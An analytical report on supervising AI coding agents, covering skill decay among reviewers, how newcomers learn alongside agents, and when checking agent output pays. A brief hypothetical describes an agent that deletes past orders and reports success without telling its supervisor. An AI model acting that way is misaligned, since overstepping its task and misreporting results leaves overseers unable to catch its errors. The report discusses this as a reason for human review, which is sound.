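In the model, supervision provides no practice, but reviewing may exercise some of the same skills as doing the task. Even a small benefit from reviewing would make a large difference to skill. If an hour of review is worth 12 minutes of doing the task, then for a developer who does a tenth of the work by hand and reviews the rest, the effective share of practice rises from 10% to 28%, and her skill settles at 61% instead of 31%.

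Reviewers may benefit from working through a problem in their heads, which is similar to mentally rehearsing a task. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they left out studies that included it because they wanted to measure forgetting without practice. They also cite an earlier analysis which found that mental rehearsal helps with both physical and mental tasks, and helps more with mental ones.

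Whether a reviewer keeps her diagnostic skills depends largely on what she does before she reads the agent's answer. Suppose a payment page fails for customers in one country. One reviewer reads the error report, guesses that the currency conversion is at fault, and then checks whether the agent looked there. Another sees that the tests pass and the agent's explanation sounds sensible, and approves. Only the first has practised diagnosis. Silent approvals doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, and many of them were probably like the second reviewer's.

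Airlines already ask crews to make a rough calculation of their own when the flight computer works out where to begin a descent, and to check each new course against the chart. Yet the pilots in the experiment had trouble navigating. Either the checks had become a formality or checking a computed answer gives pilots too little practice at navigating. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring but question whether people can keep it up with a system that seldom fails.

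Practice also works better when people learn whether they were right. Arthur and colleagues note that earlier researchers linked missing or poor feedback to skill loss. A developer who repairs a fault by hand soon finds out whether the program runs, but a reviewer often never hears about the errors she approved, so she can't learn from them.

Reviewing an agent's code is likely to preserve some skills better than others. It gives a developer plenty of practice in reading code and recognising common faults, but very little in starting from an empty file, choosing a design or finding the cause of a failure when nobody has suggested one. She would need those less practised skills if the agent got stuck.

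### Whether a lost skill still matters

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few accountants add up long columns by hand, and a developer who forgets the exact command for sorting a list can look it up in seconds. Losing such a skill matters little if the tool is nearly always available and mistakes are easy to see.

Colonoscopy shows how a loss of skill can be acceptable for an organisation overall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI arrives. With AI they find them in 33%, but their rate without it falls to 22%. The hospital's overall detection rate would be higher than before if it used AI in more than about 55% of examinations, and lower if it used AI in fewer. Patients examined without the software, for instance because it had broken down, would be worse off.

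This calculation assumes that AI brings a real benefit. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial gained nothing from it, so any loss of skill would have left them worse off. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of newer screening methods, notes that many of the extra growths found with AI are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. The calculation also assumes that a doctor's weaker skill doesn't affect her work with the software on. If she stops checking areas the software hasn't marked, the 33% could fall too.

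Losing a skill matters most to a supervisor of agents when she needs it to judge their work. She can forget the sorting command and still notice that a list is in the wrong order. But if she forgets how records in a database depend on one another, she may not notice that a delete button will erase past orders, and the agent may not tell her. This loss matters even if the agent never breaks down, because she was supposed to catch such mistakes.

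A supervisor may also need her old skills when the agent is unavailable or can't solve a problem. How much skill an organisation has to keep depends on how long it can wait. A design studio whose agent is down for a day can usually postpone the work. A hospital or a payments company may need somebody who can take over within minutes, and it can't rebuild two years of lost practice during the emergency. It needs to know who still has that ability, even though not everyone must have it. Pilots overrate their own flying, which suggests that asking people isn't a reliable way to find out.

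## Which skills supervision rewards, and how newcomers acquire them

Newcomers who learn a job alongside agents may never acquire the skills that their seniors risk losing, as Bainbridge feared for later generations of plant operators. This problem of skill formation differs from skill decay because newcomers have no earlier practice to fall back on. What newcomers have to learn depends on which skills supervision uses.

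### Knowing the problem

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

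A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language therefore counts as a beginner. Someone can also be rated an expert without knowing how to program, as when an accountant tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spots the case the script gets wrong.

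| Outcome | Novices | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Verified success means the user seemed to get what she wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or her confirmation. An abandoned session is one that hit trouble, failed and produced no code. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to be nearly as useful as mastery.

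Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but perhaps only because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

### One transcript, two ratings

These figures probably exaggerate the value of expertise, because a model rated both the user and the result from the same transcript. The expertise rating depended on how precisely the user framed her instructions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she corrected Claude or Claude corrected her. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. If a session goes badly for reasons outside her control, Claude may correct her more often, which makes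 her look like a novice.

A modest bias in how the model labels users could produce the whole gap. Suppose expertise makes no difference, and 300 of 1,000 sessions succeed. If the model labels the user a novice in 5% of the successful sessions and 12% of the other 700, users labeled novices succeed in 15 of 99 sessions and everyone else in 285 of 901. Those rates are 15% and 32%, close to what Anthropic found.

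Anthropic compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and broad type of user. This helps if experts choose easier tasks, but it doesn't remove any bias in the ratings. Checking the ratings against a stronger model that reads the same transcripts doesn't remove it either, since that model could make the same mistake.

A better method is to test people's knowledge before they start. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming, then had them build a small browser game. It randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Quiz scores predicted how well the chatbot users completed the game, but not how well the agent users did. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their finished code better.

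This supports Anthropic's finding that a coding background matters less for getting a task done. It can't confirm the value of knowing the problem, because every student received the same list of requirements. Students could also finish the game without understanding how it worked, so a success rate can miss gaps in understanding. The link between expertise and success is probably real, because it is hard to ask for a correct result without knowing what one looks like, but its size is uncertain.

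### Four skills

Anthropic's study and the interviews and observations of developers suggest that supervisors mainly need to specify tasks, know what to verify, diagnose failures and judge when to step in. Part of each skill is new with agents, and part is something people have so far learned by doing the work themselves.

| Skill | New with agents | Learned by doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying a task | Writing down limits that a colleague would take for granted | Knowing that deleting a customer could also delete past orders |
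| Knowing what to verify | Looking for changes nobody requested, and not relying on the agent's own summary | Knowing which mistakes are likely and which would be expensive |
| Diagnosing a failure | Telling an unclear instruction from a bad repair | Tracing a symptom back to its cause |
| Judging when to step in | Choosing between another prompt, a fresh start and a manual fix | Seeing early that an approach won't work |

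The new skills may be fairly quick to learn. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote significantly better prompts after one hour with an AI tutor. The study didn't compare the tutor with other teaching, and an hour of practice alone might have helped. The participants already knew how to program, so they were learning how to phrase a request more than how to decide what to ask for.

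The skills in the right-hand column take longer to learn, and studies of skilled supervisors provide little evidence about how newcomers could learn them. Park and colleagues, for example, accepted only developers with at least three years of professional or graduate research experience. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage records in general have this limit, because they capture the use of existing skills much better than the formation of new ones. Measuring skill formation, like measuring skill decay, requires testing people without the AI.

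### Learning a library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

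The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI users weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

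The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how Trio fails. This is worrying because finding and explaining errors is one of the skills a supervisor needs most. The gap was smallest in reading code, which both groups had practised.

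The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
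| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn if they keep trying to understand the work. But nobody assigned them to these patterns, so curious or capable people may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Those who kept asking the AI for repairs may have done so because they were already lost. The groups are also very small, and the best score comes from two people.

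The participants were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had coded for at least seven years, so the trial is better evidence about experienced staff learning a new tool than about people in their first job. They were told to work as fast as possible, used a chat assistant based on a 2024 model, and took the quiz immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because people using an agent need to think less about what to ask.

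### Trials that agree and disagree

The browser game experiment partly supports that expectation. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. They did slightly better than the other group, but worse once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the better code they started from.

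However, the agent users did not clearly fall behind on questions about how the game would behave if part of the code changed. A supervisor needs to answer that kind of question more often than she needs to remember a function's name. The experiment also measured only how well people understood one program, not whether they learned a skill that carries over to the next.

The learning loss can last beyond the session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who didn't. The students with AI scored higher on the programming task (89% vs. 69%) but lower on a quiz about what they remembered (41% vs. 53%). Two days later, the quiz scores were 39% and 52%. The gap barely changed, so the AI users had probably learned less initially rather than forgotten faster.

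People who get used to help may also give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment with 168 people. Those who had just lost access to AI solved fewer of the remaining problems than people who never had it (76% compared with 89%) and skipped more. Some of this could be annoyance at losing the tool. If it reflects a habit, it would hurt diagnosis in particular, because finding the cause of a failure often means trying several wrong explanations first.

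Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Students who had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past about ten others. The gain lasted at least a week, though the essays were little better.

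Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. They found no reliable effect on exam results overall. Students who learned with AI did much better than other students when they could also use it in the exam (0.76 standard deviations). When they couldn't, they did about the same (−0.06), though that estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be a moderate loss or a small gain.

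These results conflict less than they seem, because people were using AI for different purposes. Contractor and Reyes asked students to learn about a topic, and the meta-analysis covers courses and lessons. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to finish a job quickly, and learning was a by-product. A junior employee with a deadline is more like them, so the negative trials are probably the better guide to what happens at work unless an employer sets time aside for learning.

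### When the expert no longer needs help

Newcomers can learn from a task only if someone gives it to them. Matt Beane, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw surgical trainees lose this chance before AI agents existed. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years observing surgery at five sites and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

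In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, so a trainee starts by helping and gradually takes over more of the operation. In robotic surgery, the surgeon steers the instruments from a console and can do most of the work alone, so the trainee mainly watches. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that these trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

Beane wrote in The Conversation that very few surgical trainees learned robotic surgery well, though all were legally entitled to perform it when they finished training. Those who succeeded bent the rules. Some specialised in robotics early, at the expense of general training, or spent long hours on simulators and surgical videos. Many also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls these practices shadow learning. They worked for some trainees, but a hospital would be unlikely to choose unsupervised struggle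 on patients as a way to train surgeons.

The surgical trainees lost practice because the robot let the expert manage without them, not because it took over the surgeon's judgement, since a surgical robot makes no decisions. The same could happen in a software team. A senior developer used to give a junior the small repairs, partly as training and partly because she had no time for them. If an agent can do them in minutes, she has to make a deliberate effort to leave any for the junior.

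A majority of people in a WashU survey agreed that routine junior tasks build the skills for more advanced work. Juniors also learn from comments on their code, but at the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved far more changes without commenting.

The comparison has limits. Observation and interviews can show how surgical trainees lost practice, but they can't measure how much worse the trainees operated as a result. A junior developer can also practise safely on a copy of a program, which a surgeon can't do with a patient. A manager can give the developer a repair to do by hand at little expense, though that doesn't show whether firms have a reason to pay for it.

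### Fewer first jobs

Some newcomers may not get a junior job at all. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment using US payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations where AI could do or speed up the largest share of the work, and grew about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the first group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

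The gap came from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or be dismissed. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. This pattern is consistent with firms giving junior tasks to AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap and do not claim to prove that AI caused it. Several other causes could explain some of it.

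| Rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Accounting for them leaves the gap almost unchanged |
| A slump in technology hiring | The gap is similar without computer occupations and slightly smaller without technology firms |
| Remote work | The gap shrinks slightly in this data, but another study of online profiles and job adverts found a larger effect |
| Problems specific to graduate jobs, such as disrupted education during the pandemic | Accounting for occupations' share of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 to 9 points |
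| The end of a pandemic boom in exposed jobs | It accounts for about 13 of the 30 points lost since mid-2020 |

The result for graduate jobs is the hardest to interpret. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. If graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, the smaller figure, which controls for education, is more accurate.

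The payroll data also show a much larger gap than national surveys do. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell behind by about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The payroll sample contains few small firms, so it would miss young people who found work in them.

Timing is another reason for caution. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the US and the UK, but these began in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, and agents that can finish a junior's task came into wide use much later. AI is therefore unlikely to have started the gap, though it may well have contributed as the gap continued to widen. The figures also count jobs, so they don't measure whether the juniors still hired learn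 less than their predecessors did.

### The case for optimism

AI can also let people do technical work they couldn't do before. A lawyer can now build a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts, and by Anthropic's figures she would succeed almost as often as a software engineer. The small gap between intermediate and expert users is also encouraging, because working knowledge of a field takes much less time to acquire than mastery. But a session can count as a success even if it leaves a fault that appears months later, and mastery may help people foresee such faults.

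AI can also be a valuable, patient tutor for beginners whose colleagues are busy. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026), 80% of students agreed that an AI reviewer had improved their coding and prepared them to review code themselves. This figure reflects students' opinions rather than test results, and developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI had helped them. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes a system that turns a coding agent's reasoning into short lessons for the developer. The system might restore some of what people used to learn by solving problems themselves, but its designers have not yet measured whether developers learn from it.

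Newcomers may also not need to learn everything their seniors did. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily fix mistakes in syntax (the exact wording a programming language requires) with AI or a web search. They expect knowledge of syntax to matter less as AI writes more of the code.

The same is less clearly true of diagnosis. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. If agents cause fewer failures or repair them unaided, supervisors will need to diagnose less often, but newcomers will also have fewer chances to learn how. They would mainly see failures that agents couldn't fix, without having practised on easier ones.

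None of these trials tested whether people who learned with AI are worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Researchers could have one group of beginners learn to program by hand and another learn with agents for several months, then ask both to find errors planted in the same agent-written work. The group trained with agents might know less about programming and still do well, because it would have seen far more of agents' mistakes.

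## When checking an agent's work pays

Even a supervisor who is good at finding an agent's mistakes has to decide which outputs to check. Checking everything may cost more than it saves, but if she checks nothing, one bad error may cost more than a year of reviews.

### The basic rule

Reviewing an output pays when:

chance of a serious error × chance that the review catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review

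The loss avoided is the cost of the error if it got through, minus the cost of correcting it at the review. If the travel booker's agent reserves a hotel for the wrong week and nobody notices until the guest arrives, a replacement room might cost $520. Changing the booking at the review might cost $20, so catching the error then avoids a loss of $500.

If a careful check takes $20 of her time and catches 70% of serious errors, checking saves her an average of $350 per serious error (70% of $500). The check breaks even when the rate of serious errors is 20 ÷ 350, or about 5.7%.

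| Bookings with a serious error | Average saving from one review | Saving minus the $20 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $35.00 | $15.00 |
| 5.7% | $20.00 | $0 |
| 3% | $10.50 | −$9.50 |
| 1% | $3.50 | −$16.50 |

Reviewing an agent's work becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves, because each review costs the same but finds fewer errors. It becomes more worthwhile as errors become more costly. At an error rate of 1%, a review pays if an error costs more than about $2,860. If an error costs $50,000, a review pays even when only one output in 1,750 contains an error. A firm that halves its agent's error rate and then gives it work where each error costs twice as much has as much reason to review as before.

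The catch rate also falls as agents improve, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If it fell from 70% to 50%, the break-even error rate would rise from 5.7% to 8%. False alarms raise the break-even rate too. If she wrongly objects to 5% of good bookings and each objection wastes $40, the original check, with its 70% catch rate, breaks even at about 6.3%.

She can also choose how carefully to check. A $5 skim that catches 30% of errors breaks even at an error rate of 3.3%. A full check costs $15 more and catches another 40% of errors, so it is worth the extra money only when the error rate is above 7.5%. Between those two rates, skimming is best, though a full check would still be better than no check in part of that range.

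### Choosing what to review

Even when checking every output costs more than it saves, checking the ones most likely to be wrong can be worthwhile. If an agent makes 1,000 bookings with an average error rate of 3%, checking them all might cost $20,000 and save $10,500. But if 200 of them are complicated trips with an error rate of 11%, and the other 800 have a rate of 1%, checking only the complicated trips would cost $4,000 and save $7,700. Checking 200 bookings at random would cost the same and save only $2,100. Selective review therefore depends on knowing which outputs the agent is likely to get wrong, which Lee and See would call trust with good resolution.

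Reviewers with no spare time should compare checks by savings per minute. If a 30-minute review of a payment change saves $120 on average, it saves $4 a minute. If a two-minute check of a price list saves $20, it saves $10 a minute, so it should come first when there isn't time for both.

The chance of a rare but expensive error is the hardest number to estimate. After 1,000 outputs without a serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, because statisticians' usual upper estimate when no errors have been found is 3 divided by the number of outputs. In the $50,000 example, the supervisor would need to check about 5,250 outputs thoroughly and find no serious errors before she could be fairly confident that reviewing no longer paid. A firm that stops reviewing after a few good months may be right to stop, but it probably doesn't have enough evidence to know.

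### What the rule leaves out

Reviewing can help maintain a supervisor's skills, particularly if she works out her own answer first. If that practice is worth $10 per review over her career, the break-even error rate in the booking example falls from 5.7% to 2.9%. But she may take the skill to another employer. If the firm expects to keep only half the benefit, it will review only when the error rate is above 4.3%, and worthwhile reviews at error rates between 2.9% and 4.3% won't get done.

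This concern has some support. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study of a large company where younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. These engineers later wrote better code and were more likely to be poached, so other firms got part of the benefit of feedback the company had paid for.

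A reviewer also learns how the system works, which can help her fix an outage faster. If her knowledge would shorten an outage by five hours, each hour costs $10,000, and one change in 5,000 causes such an outage, that knowledge is worth another $10 per review. The firm keeps most of this benefit, but it may still invest too little in review, because a manager judged on this quarter's output has little reason to pay for a faster recovery next year.

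Finally, the person who delegates a task may not bear all of the loss from its errors. If the travel firm pays only $200 of the $500 loss and its customer pays the rest, the firm will stop checking when the error rate is below 14.3%, rather than 5.7%. The same thing can happen among colleagues. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target rewarded developers for merged changes, while the load per reviewer doubled. People can also demand too much review if somebody else has to do it, as when a compliance manager asks for a second approval from another department.

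Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) show formally in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* why competing firms would check too little. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checking, but some of the benefit, such as better tools and knowledge about failures, goes to everyone. Each firm also bears only part of the harm when its agents fail. They recommend measures including strict liability and mandatory insurance. In the booking example, full liability would bring the threshold back to 5.7%, though some firms might respond with reviews that produce paperwork and catch few errors.

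### Supervisors who handle exceptions

The review rule takes the supervisor's pay and skill as given, but economists try to explain them with models of organisations. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano introduced a model of knowledge hierarchies, firms in which most people do routine work and pass on only the problems they can't solve. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends this model to AI.

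Problems in the model range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a worker with knowledge of 0.8 solves the easiest 80%. She takes the rest to a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends a fixed amount of time on each request whether or not she knows the answer. If *z* is the workers' knowledge and *h* is the share of the solver's working period that one request takes, she can support this many workers:

workers per solver = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

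A solver can support more workers when those workers solve more of their problems themselves. If each request for help takes the solver half a period, one solver can support ten workers who solve 80% of their problems, or twenty who solve 90%.

This works only because workers know when they are stuck, and because an unsolved problem produces no output rather than a harmful one. A solver who had to spend half a period checking each output could support only two workers, however good those workers were. The model fits a driverless car that requests help much better than a coding agent that deletes past orders and reports success.

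Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and are cheap enough to be plentiful. The effect on human supervisors depends on how much the agents know. Basic agents know as much as the people who previously did routine work. They make that work cheaper, which increases the demand for supervisors. Some former workers move into the role, so the number of supervisors rises, and the new ones know less than the old ones did.

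Advanced agents match some of the former solvers in knowledge. They can both do routine work and answer questions, so the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work. Fewer people supervise, but those who remain know more and have larger teams.

A person who supervises AI agents earns the number of agents she supports multiplied by the value she adds to each. If she can solve 95% of problems and the agents can solve 60%, she adds 0.35 (0.95 − 0.60) to each. She supports five of them, so she earns 5 × 0.35, or 1.75 times the value of one solved problem. If the agents improve to 80%, she supports ten but earns only 10 × 0.15, or 1.5 times that value, because the number of agents doubles while the value she adds to each falls by more than half.

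In the main version of Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people always earn more than they did before AI, and people who know exactly as much as the agents earn less. If AI can give advice but can't do the work itself, it helps the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower.

The evidence for these shifts is limited. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on company mergers reported that AI had taken over document review and left junior lawyers more time for complex work. This fits the prediction for basic agents, but the survey predates modern agents and relies on the lawyers' own accounts.

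### Who learns from whom

Ide and Talamàs treat each person's knowledge as fixed. In Ide's later model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each novice works with one expert and becomes as skilled as that expert, so the skill of the next generation depends on which experts take on novices.

Suppose there are 1,000 novices and each expert needs five to run a project. Only the best 200 experts can then find enough novices. If automation reduces the need to four, the 200 novices they no longer need go to 50 less skilled experts. All 1,000 novices still have jobs, and output rises at once because machines do more of the routine work and more experts are producing. But the best 200 experts now train only 800 novices, so their methods spread more slowly. Growth can therefore slow later even if entry-level employment doesn't fall.

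In the model, novices would pay to stay with the best experts if they could borrow against their future earnings. They can't borrow, because a lender can't repossess a skill. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less useful to the expert.

The result could go the other way if automation also frees the experts' time. If each project needs four novices instead of five, but an expert can run 50% more projects, the expert trains six novices instead of five. Whether this happens with AI agents probably depends on how long their work takes to check, because review could use up all the time the expert saves. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about which experts young workers move to. The model leaves out how well different experts teach, which may matter as much as how skilled they are.

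### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the main limit on what firms can get from AI. In their model, more computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate, but the cost of verifying a result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. A firm verifies a task only if doing so costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. In the booking example, a firm that bears the whole loss would have a budget of $35 at an error rate of 10% and $10.50 at 3%.

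As automation gets cheaper, more tasks cost little to hand to an agent but too much to verify. Catalini and colleagues argue that competing firms will often delegate these tasks anyway. They expect firms to pay for expert checking where failures are costly to them, as in health care, finance and defence, and elsewhere to check only a sample or nothing at all.

In the model, pay can rise faster than experience. An expert with four times a colleague's experience needs a quarter of the time to verify work, but if she earns eight times as much, her verification costs twice as much. The most experienced supervisors could then be both very well paid and too expensive for most tasks.

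Experts' skills are also at risk, because experience in this model fades without practice. If routine work halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost work with simulated practice. Experts' corrections also become training data that helps automate their jobs.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that verification can't become cheaper as quickly as automation. Some verification is already cheap, since a program can run thousands of tests in minutes, and Catalini and colleagues accept that mathematical proofs are easy to check. AI reviewers could reduce the cost further, though they may miss the same errors as the agent. The treatment of feedback time is also debatable. Catalini and colleagues count the wait for a result as a cost because the reviewer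 remains responsible throughout, even though waiting ten years for an investment's result doesn't take ten years of her time. That reasoning suits a partner in an investment firm better than an employee who reviews code.

| Model | Number of supervisors | Pay | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ide and Talamàs, basic agents | Rises | The most knowledgeable gain | New supervisors know less than existing ones |
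| Ide and Talamàs, advanced agents | Falls | The most knowledgeable gain, but people who know only as much as the agents lose | Those who remain know more |
| Ide | More experts run projects, each with fewer novices | Expertise becomes more valuable | May grow more slowly from one generation to the next |
| Catalini and colleagues | Too few to check everything | Rises for scarce experts | Falls unless firms replace the lost practice |

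In all three models, expertise becomes more valuable, at least for the people who have the most of it. The models differ on numbers partly because Ide and Talamàs's supervisors only answer requests for help, while those in Catalini and colleagues' model must establish whether the work is right. Most supervisors of coding agents do both, but a large part of their work is review, so advanced agents will probably free less of their time than Ide and Talamàs's model implies.

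### The productivity J-curve

A firm that decides how much to check still has to write tests, change its review rules and train people. Imas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the work of making such changes may be hiding AI's benefits. In what the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called the productivity J-curve, measured productivity first falls because staff spend time on reorganisation that doesn't count as output, then rises when the new arrangements start working.

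A firm with 100 employees might normally produce 100 units a year. In its first year with agents, ten people spend their time writing tests and redesigning the work while the other 90 become 5% more productive, so the firm produces 94.5 units. The next year all 100 return to production and are 15% more productive than at the start, so it produces 115. Anyone who looked only at the first year would conclude that the agents had made the firm less productive.

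The best evidence comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used detailed US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found significant productivity losses before medium-term gains. They attribute the losses to costly changes in production, not just to gaps in measurement. According to the Census Bureau's abstract of the paper, factories that used AI had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, while profits fell in the short run. The half-finished goods resemble the changes that pile up awaiting review when only the developers speed up.

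According to MIT Sloan, older firms lost more in the short term, and early adopters later grew faster. The later gains may be overstated if the firms with the worst losses closed before their recovery could be measured. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reports that factories with higher productivity in 2019 were less likely to use AI by 2021, so some of the adopters' poor performance may predate the AI. Industrial AI of that period was also very different from today's agents.

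Recent data from firms are inconclusive on whether agents follow the same path. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found positive productivity gains that varied by sector. Those gains don't look like the bottom of a J-curve, but executives may not notice the hours their staff spend on checking.

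Economists also disagree about national figures. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson saw signs of a productivity take-off in US jobs data, while Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no effect of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data. Slok was unsure whether a J-curve explained this. His caution seems right, because a J-curve can explain almost any period without gains if nobody specifies how long the dip should last.

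### More code, few more releases

Software data show in more detail where gains disappear. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoided comparing adopters with people who used AI privately but appeared not to.

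In one study, autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller at later stages of the work, closer to the finished product.

| Activity | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
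|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. In the simplest case, with one stage at which code and human effort count equally, the formula is:

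output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code yields 24% more output, and even an unlimited amount yields only 26% more. With an elasticity of 1, 2.8 times as much code would yield 67% more output.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the same decline it is meant to explain, so it doesn't prove that people are the bottleneck. Part of the decline may come from what they counted. Agents may write more lines to do the same job, and a team that releases monthly will still make twelve releases a year even if each contains twice as many features. The study also relies mainly on public projects and has only indirect measures of quality. Still, a drop from 180% to 30% is probably too large for counting problems to explain entirely, and it fits the evidence that review capacity grows more slowly than code.

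Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps had generally become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. More review would help only with poor quality.

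These results only partly support the J-curve. Releases rose less than coding activity, but a J-curve would normally begin with a fall. The gap could close if teams are still learning to test and release so much code, or it could last if releases are limited by the number of people who can judge whether a change is right. Among teams that have used agents for several years, releases should start to catch up with code only if the first explanation is correct.

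## Ways of organising supervision that have been tested

A company with too few people who can judge agents' work can give those people less of it to review or help them catch more errors in what they do review. It also has to keep their skills from fading. Researchers have tested ways to do all three, but few tests measured whether supervisors let fewer serious errors through.

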